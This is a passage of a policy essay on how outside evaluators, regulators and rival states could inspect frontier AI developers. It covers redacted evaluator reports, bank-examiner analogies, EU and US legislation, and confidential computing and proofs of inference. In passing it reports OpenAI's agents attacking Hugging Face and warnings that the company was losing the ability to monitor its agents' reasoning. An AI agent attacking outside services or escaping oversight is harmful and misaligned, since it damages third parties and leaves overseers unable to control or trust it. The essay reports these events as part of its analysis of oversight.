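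This is a serious argument, and it also suits Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. But the causes of the speed-up are what a reader most needs to know. Progress may slow again if the speed-up came from a few tricks that Anthropic has now used up, but it may not if the cause was AI systems that get better at research with each generation.

The finding that models are improving faster has the most public support. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published its own figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models. METR's researchers had also thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, so they were probably not trying to confirm something they already believed. But all these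 figures rest on data from one company, and an outsider cannot reproduce them. Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue that the underlying pace had hardly changed.

Readers mostly have to trust METR on the claim that AI caused the speed-up. The published evidence includes informal polls in which employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and one person working faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

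The forecast about obstacles is the least useful part to an outsider, since METR doubted it and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes, in a German translation on uncutnews.ch titled *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The team also disagreed internally, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. When inspectors search training data for viral genomes, a short verdict is nearly all the public needs, because another competent inspector would probably reach the same one. But two competent teams could have drawn different numbers from Anthropic's data. METR admits that the public has to rely on its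 judgement far more than is ideal on a question this important.

A second team could read the full report under the same duty of secrecy and publish only whether it agreed. This would help the public judge whether METR's reading was unusual while revealing almost nothing more to rivals. Mowshowitz goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full text. Anthropic could also release some of the evidence once other developers have found the same methods independently.

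### "Nothing important is missing"

Other redacted reports are easier to trust because the evaluators could say that the cuts did not matter. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR employee, listed these omissions in an online discussion and said none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

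When Anthropic redacts its own reports, METR can sometimes compare the public and full versions. METR (2025) read the full text of Anthropic's first sabotage report and found that the redactions were on balance justified and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) did the same in March 2026 for the report on Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether Anthropic's stated reasons held up. A review by someone who has seen both versions is about the best assurance readers can get without seeing the redacted text.

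METR and Redwood made a weaker statement after the investigation of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. Reuters reports that they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. That may well be true, but a change of emphasis can alter what a hurried reader takes away even when all the facts remain.

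Readers must take such statements on trust too, but they are useful because evaluators won't always be able to make them. If METR normally says that nothing important is missing, readers have reason to suspect an important omission when it doesn't. In November, METR said openly that much of the best evidence had been removed. Under the rules of the summer pilot, readers could infer nothing from silence, because METR and Redwood could not mention redactions in any case. Every agreement should include a right to disclose the existence and importance of redactions, since this reveals very little of what a company wants to keep secret.

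### Who pays, and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore has little need for any one company's fees, but donors cannot give it access to unreleased models. Donations can also create bias, since donors who fund research on AI risk may be more interested in alarming results than in dull ones.

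OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for favorable results, but the hope of another contract may still influence an assessor. OpenAI has a closer relationship with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but anyone reading Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

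Access may influence evaluators more than money does. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for privileged access. METR and Redwood said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

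METR has still published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic used as evidence. In November it said that the public version of a later Anthropic risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic continued to work with METR after the first review and gave it more access that autumn, which suggests that frank criticism need not end the relationship. But one company's response is weak evidence of how others would react, and a less established evaluator might not risk such criticism.

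The companies also choose who inspects them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Some vetting is reasonable, because a developer should not have to admit someone who is about to join a rival. But a company that can reject people without giving a reason can also keep out its sharpest critics, much as Iran kept out the nuclear agency's enrichment specialists.

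In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. METR added a call for timely publication in October, and it has promised that its own report on Anthropic will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's stated principles overlap with these conditions. The company said in September that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should control their findings, and that everyone should disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

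The remaining disagreement is mainly about who decides what is confidential. The one-page White House accord that the companies signed in September does not settle this, because it requires independent evaluation without explaining how evaluators should carry it out. Even if evaluators had full control over their findings, the companies would still choose the evaluators. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign a qualified team to each company, which would have a limited right to object to the assignment.

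### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company had linked the decision to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the company told him, only in conversation and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the company was really firing him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

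KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

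OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. In its full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

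Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. The researchers may have committed a real breach, since OpenAI's permission for METR to see certain records did not entitle every employee to send METR other records. They may also have broken only a minor rule, which OpenAI enforced harshly because it disliked their views or the people they were talking to.

Employees who don't know what they may tell an assessor will probably say very little. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what staff may share with assessors and whom to ask when in doubt. It could also treat an honest mistake as an incident to record, because telling too much to an assessor bound to secrecy is a much smaller problem than a leak to a rival.

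## Could the law compel inspection and punish leaks?

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies under contracts that give them no power to force entry. A developer can decline to sign, or it can sign, later refuse them access and pay damages, since courts seldom order a company to keep working with people it wants to leave.

Evaluators also struggle to enforce the terms they already have. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says the work often needs at least 20. SecureBio could not realistically sue, because a developer is unlikely to share its next model with a nonprofit that has taken it to court. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining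 power and that changing this would take legal mandates.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it. If an inspector sold a training method to a rival, the developer could sue the inspector for breach, but not the rival. American trade secret law fills part of this gap. The owner of a secret can sue a company that acquires it if the company knows, or should know, that somebody obtained it improperly. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. But carelessness is not a crime under these laws, and the federal statute does not let a judge bar someone from a job merely because of what they know, so it does little about what an inspector remembers.

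A confidentiality contract with the developer also cannot stop a litigant or a congressional committee from subpoenaing an evaluator's notes. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The outsiders who investigated that attack hold the kind of notes that lawyers ask for.

### What bank examiners have that METR lacks

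The bank examiners to whom Anthropic compared its METR team have strong legal powers. Tahyar (2025), a banking lawyer, told a congressional committee that formal bank examination in America began in New York in 1829. Today the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, examines national banks and stations examiners at the largest ones all year. Federal law lets examiners look thoroughly into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination risks five years in prison. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because it needs a charter to operate, and regulators can fine it, remove its managers and, as a last resort, close it.

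Anthropic withholds its lawyers' communications from METR for a sound reason. A company that shows such papers to an outsider may have to show them to its opponents in court. Congress removed this risk for banks in 2006, when it passed a rule that lets a bank give a privileged document to its regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. Congress could extend that rule to AI inspectors with a few lines of legislation.

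Bank examiners' reports, ratings and accompanying letters belong to the regulator. The Federal Reserve treats this "confidential supervisory information" as its own property even when it is in the bank's files. A bank may not publish its own rating. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports, and regulators can resist subpoenas for them, though a judge may overrule the regulator. In the AI agreements, by contrast, the company decides what to black out.

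Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses business secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. Prosecutors in the New York Fed leak instead used a law against stealing government property. For a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take a job with a bank they examined. Violators face a fine of up to 250,000 dollars and a ban from the industry. The OCC also normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank to another post after about five years, to keep examiners from becoming too comfortable with the bank.

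Critics say examiners still grow comfortable with the banks they supervise. The New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs in 2011, and she concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to soften the finding and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. In 2014 journalists published secret recordings she had made, in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank. Without the recordings, the public would have had nothing to judge by, because the secrecy that protects banks also covers the work of their supervisors. Tahyar, who wants to reform supervision, similarly complains that most people know very little about how it works.

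Examiners can also find a problem and do too little about it. The three large banks that collapsed in the spring of 2023 had ranked 14th, 16th and 29th in the country a few months earlier, according to Tarullo (2026). One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they identified.

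Like bank examiners, AI evaluators read internal papers, question staff over months and depend on the goodwill of people they may have to criticise. But a bank examiner can stay silent in public because the regulator can issue orders in private. METR can't issue orders, so its influence comes almost entirely from publishing. A law that bound AI evaluators to a bank examiner's secrecy, without a regulator to act on their findings, would leave them with less influence than they have now.

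Bank examiners and AI inspectors also need different cooling-off rules. The bank rule exists mainly to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. It leaves them free to join a competitor of the bank they examined, which would gain little because information about a bank's loans soon goes out of date. An AI developer has more to fear from an inspector who joins a rival than from one who joins the developer itself, and a law copied from banking would not restrict moves to rivals.

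Bank examiners also have agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risky assets, while AI evaluators have nothing so settled. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules, objected that the blueprint's outside audits and tests for severe risks rely on methods that do not yet exist.

### What regulators can demand today

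The European Union can already inspect a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

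A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of 50 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But these articles only let the Commission request an evaluation, with reasons and a deadline. They don't create resident examiners or give European officials the right to enter an office in San Francisco, so a developer that refuses risks losing money and customers in Europe.

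Article 78 requires the Commission, its experts and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they have finished. The Act sets no penalty for an individual who leaks. The Commission can discipline its officials, while outside experts are liable under their contracts and national law.

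The Union itself must pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the course of their duties, which is more than the chemical weapons inspectorate offers. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence that his employer was breaking competition law. The Commission gave the company documents that helped it identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half of his losses. A developer whose code leaked from an EU institution could bring a claim on the same basis, though it would be difficult to prove how much money the developer had lost from a leaked idea.

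The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes further by having signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test their riskiest models. Signatories may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The second exception is generous because the field has so few evaluators. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which gives them more reason to comply than its voluntary status suggests.

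California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure but not an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

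SB 53 lets a developer cut trade secrets from what it publishes, but the developer must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years, which the attorney general could request in an investigation. A company can still technically comply with such a law by writing a document just for that purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

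California may soon go further. On 16 November 2026, its government recommended that licensed verifiers continuously assess large developers, with enough access to do so, and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If the legislature agrees, the state would receive passages like those Anthropic removed from METR's November report. The recommendations are not yet binding, so California cannot yet order a model shut down under them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

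The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions, and any FTC employee who publishes this information without authority commits a crime. The agency has opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. US officials are still mostly limited to demanding documents, whereas European officials can already demand access to a model.

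### The accord and the bills

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but each company could choose its own and agree the terms. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The deadline makes it easier to see which companies have not kept their promise, but missing it breaks no law.

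Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would replace the promise with a legal duty. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, released in draft by its sponsors on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Instead of government testers, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check developers' work.

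In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier company would have to give these evaluators employee-like access. They could be civil servants or staff of government-licensed private organisations. Amodei cites bank supervision as the model, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the outline. Developers would share their most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators but would not necessarily publish it.

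Another November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is firmer about who should inspect. It calls for federal examiners with full access to facilities and models, and would limit them to national security so that they stay out of business decisions. It notes that the Pentagon already stations its own staff in weapons makers' factories to oversee work as it happens.

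| Proposal | Who inspects | What they may see | Who keeps the secrets | What a leaker faces under existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditor the company hires | What the company agrees to show | Auditor, under contract | A suit for breach, or prosecution for trade secret theft |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal or outside use | Government | Up to a year in prison and loss of the job |
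| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Models awaiting approval | Verifiers and the new regulator | For verifiers, as under the accord |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Evidence needed for evaluations | Verifiers and the new regulator | For verifiers, as under the accord |
| Amodei's outline | Officials or licensed private evaluators | Roughly what an employee sees | Evaluators, regulators or both | Depends on who employs the evaluator |

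The last column relies on existing law because the debate has focused on who inspects and who can block a model. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills in detail but mention no duty of secrecy or penalty for leaks. Neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This omission matters most for private verifiers, because the Trade Secrets Act is aimed at federal officials and a careless verifier might face nothing worse than a lawsuit. An early draft of the framework behind FRONTIER would also have shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Developers would be right to object if such a shield covered mishandled secrets.

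Tax law is a better model. Disclosing a tax return without authority is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, for contractors as well as officials, and the taxpayer can sue the government for damages. In January 2024 a judge gave the full five years to Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who had passed the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other rich Americans to news organisations. The case shows that the law can reach a private inspector, but also that deterrence has limits. Littlejohn leaked the records because he believed it was right, and he was not paid, so a fine meant to outweigh a leaker's profit would not have deterred him.

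A leak offence would need an exception for inspectors who report a crime they discover. Without one, a developer might threaten to have an inspector prosecuted for reporting what the inspection was meant to find. Federal trade secret law already has an exception for people who confidentially tell a government official about a suspected violation, and an AI law could copy it.

The American constitution would not prevent compulsory visits. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses them entry, but it allowed judges to grant one based on a neutral inspection schedule, without evidence of wrongdoing. Resident inspectors would be easier to justify as a condition of a licence, which is how the government supervises banks and nuclear power plants. MONITOR comes closest to this approach. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a full licensing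 system, with federal charters for AI companies modelled on those for national banks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes.

### Would the government keep the secrets?

The technology industry's main objection is that compulsory audits would put trade secrets at risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, a trade group, raised this objection to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier bipartisan bill, and safety groups replied that having no independent verifiers would be riskier. They may be right, but their reply doesn't address the risk to trade secrets.

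The bank regulators' record supports NetChoice. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email and could read highly sensitive information about the condition of banks, which it used in examinations. Seventy years of secrecy law had not prevented the breach. JPMorgan Chase and another large bank then cut back what they sent the OCC electronically. Stolen weights would do far more damage than a stolen assessment of a bank's loans.

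This argument is strong against sending weights or training code to a government office, but much weaker against inspection on the developer's premises. California's proposal to send regulators unredacted findings would create a tempting target, so letting officials read the sensitive passages on site would be safer. Developers also have some legal protection against the government itself. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted for approval, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses one after promising by law to keep it confidential.

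### Capture and the shortage of inspectors

Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would hand oversight of the whole industry to Anthropic's friends, because the outside evaluators come from the same small movement as the company and depend on the same donors. The piece exaggerates, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is hard to reconcile with its claim, but the ties are real. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them. A bank would not be allowed to hire its own examiner from a business partner, but Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide reports that Accenture runs a joint business with Anthropic and that Anthropic pays it for the evaluation.

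Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to keep the verifiers honest. In the FRONTIER Act's press materials on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom has campaigned for such bodies, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose their verifier, competition could encourage leniency, because that is the easiest way to win a client. In June Anthropic itself proposed a remedy, a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It also wanted evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, a condition that Accenture would not meet.

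Government inspectors would avoid the payment problem, but Segarra's experience suggests that they can also be captured. They would also be hard to find. Freedman told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Disqualifying everyone with past ties would leave only inspectors who could not understand the work. Requiring inspectors to disclose past ties and banning current ones, such as shares or a pending job offer, seems more practical.

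Pay is the easier part of the shortage to fix. Congress lets the bank regulators set salaries above the normal civil service scale, and the OCC covers its costs with fees from the banks it supervises. An AI inspectorate could charge frontier developers the same way, provided the fee was compulsory and no company could reduce it by complaining about its inspectors.

Training people and agreeing on tests would take longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem given the pace of AI. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a dangerous model but would have no resident inspectors to identify it. Congress could shorten that gap by giving legal force to the access METR already has at Anthropic and requiring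 other developers to match it while the government hires its own examiners.

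## Could rival states rely on human inspectors, or would computation serve them better?

Congress could require American developers to admit inspectors and make leaking by inspectors a crime punishable by prison. It has no such power over a laboratory in Beijing, and no court can easily punish a government for exploiting what its inspectors learned abroad. Rival states therefore need a method that works even when each expects the other to cheat and to use inspections for spying.

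Harack and colleagues describe methods that range from fully automated tests to open-ended human inspection. In the most automated method, a computer runs agreed tests on the secret data and releases only the result. In the least automated, human inspectors explore the data freely and can use the same tests. Full automation is riskier for the verifier, because a fixed test finds only what its designers thought of. The inspected party takes a greater risk with human inspectors, who can't be made to forget what they have seen.

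Harack and colleagues would leave the routine checks to computers. They would call people in when a test flags a problem, when the verifier challenges a result, or when nobody has yet written a test for the question.

### Whose inspectors have states accepted?

Past arms control agreements give some idea of which inspectors rivals will admit. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by who does the inspecting. They did this work at a two-day event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre ran in April 2026. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms from bilateral agreements, the two parties used their own inspectors. The parties also did so in 53 per cent of the 38 mechanisms from multilateral agreements, and the rest relied on a body created by the treaty or on an existing organisation. Such institutions run only 21 per cent of all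 the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges.

Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters when states are adversaries. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that large treaties tend to create institutions anyway, since a hundred states cannot all inspect each other. The challenge mechanisms cluster in those large treaties.

The counts cover what governments agreed to, not how often anyone used a mechanism or whether it detected cheating. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Thirteen cases is also a very small sample, and the 99 mechanisms are not independent because one treaty can supply several. All the agreements date from 1959 to 2015, before governments had any reason to negotiate over AI models.

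The bilateral figure is probably the most relevant to AI, because an early agreement might well involve only the United States and China. If they followed precedent, each would send its own officials, who would report to the government that most wants the other's secrets. A missile inspector did little harm by telling Washington the length of a Soviet missile, but an AI inspector could tell a government how to train a better model. Rivals therefore have good reason to give each other's inspectors access to the machines but not to the data.

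In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same database but count 33 treaties in it. They want a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unusual reading would automatically trigger a visit, so no government would have to make an accusation.

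The comparison with older treaties partly fails because sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Pay is another difficulty, since inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

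### Running agreed code on secret data

Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model could help someone design a pathogen. China will not hand over the weights, and the United States will not hand over its test questions, which contain dangerous knowledge themselves. Confidential computing would let them run the test without exchanging either:

1. Both sides read the test program, agree to it and compute its fingerprint.
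2. A processor with protected memory loads the program and signs a statement of its fingerprint, using a secret key built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint. China then sends its encrypted weights and the United States its encrypted questions, with keys that only the protected program can use.
4. The program decrypts both inside the protected memory, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
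5. It releases the agreed verdict, such as whether the score passed a threshold, along with a fingerprint of the weights. Then it erases the rest.

Verification by computation already works between organisations on good terms. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Nvidia's recent AI chips support the technique, so states could begin without designing new hardware. Anthropic has also studied it as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data.

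Confidential computing is much less safe between enemies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that it shifts trust to the chip's maker, including its master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company. The United States would have to worry about the machine's location, because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could sign a statement about a program that never ran. Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A state that hosts the machine could try such attacks with the help of a national laboratory. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data even while confidential computing is on.

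Harack concludes that the technique is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it against the United States or China would be foolhardy. This distinction seems fair.

Better hardware will take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that the ones treaties most need, such as chips that count their own calculations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip-level mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

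Ansari also argues, by analogy with the IAEA's methods, that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break into. That standard suits the verifier, who can reject a result if someone has tampered with the hardware. It does much less for the inspected party, whose model weights may already have been stolen by the time the tampering is discovered.

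### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Unlike confidential computing, which relies on a chip, a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and expresses every step of the calculation as equations. From these it computes a proof that the committed weights produce the model's answer to that question. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

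The check can be quick because of a simple fact about polynomials: two different polynomials of degree *d* or less have the same value at no more than *d* points. The proof turns the developer's claim into a statement that two polynomials are identical. If the claim is false, they differ, and comparing them at one random point, drawn from a set of *N* points, misses the difference with probability at most

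*d*/*N*

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) draws these points from a set of about 2¹²⁴. With *d* = 10, a false claim would pass one comparison less than once in 10³⁶ attempts. A full proof needs many comparisons, and Solberg puts the overall chance of error at 2⁻¹⁰³.

The developer adds random numbers to mask the values the proof discloses, so that the proof reveals nothing else. Sable skips this step, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

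Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model with 400 billion weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its designers think could help to check limits on the pace of AI development. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens a second on the same model with a single H100 chip. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the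 model.

A state could do this much computation for a test. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the model's top choice after a given text, but one token is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Proving the answers to ten thousand questions of 1,000 tokens each would take one chip about 25 hours.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. If the proof cost 72 times as much as the training, the proof for a 100 million dollar run would cost 7.2 billion dollars. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving training, took 130.6 seconds to produce a proof for a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion weights, while developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

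FlashProve also proves the behaviour of a copy of the model. The copy uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas developers usually serve models with floating-point arithmetic and some randomness in the choice of token. Solberg reports that the copy's top choice differed from the original's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. Sable also uses a whole-number copy, which differed at 13.7 per cent. A state might therefore prove that the copy refused to explain how to make a pathogen, even though the original sometimes explained it.

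Song's system avoids the copy by checking random samples of the original calculation, with some tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the calculation is bad, *k* samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)*ᵏ*

Song's default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the calculation is bad. They use 105 samples from each of three pools, which makes the chance of a miss about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It must be that small because Song allows for a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. Catching a developer who fakes only a tenth of the work would take 691 samples from each pool. This approach is suited to checking whether a state has swapped one model for another, but it could miss small changes to a model's answers.

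Checks that use less computation can also reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof, but each check reveals some of the model's weights to the verifier.

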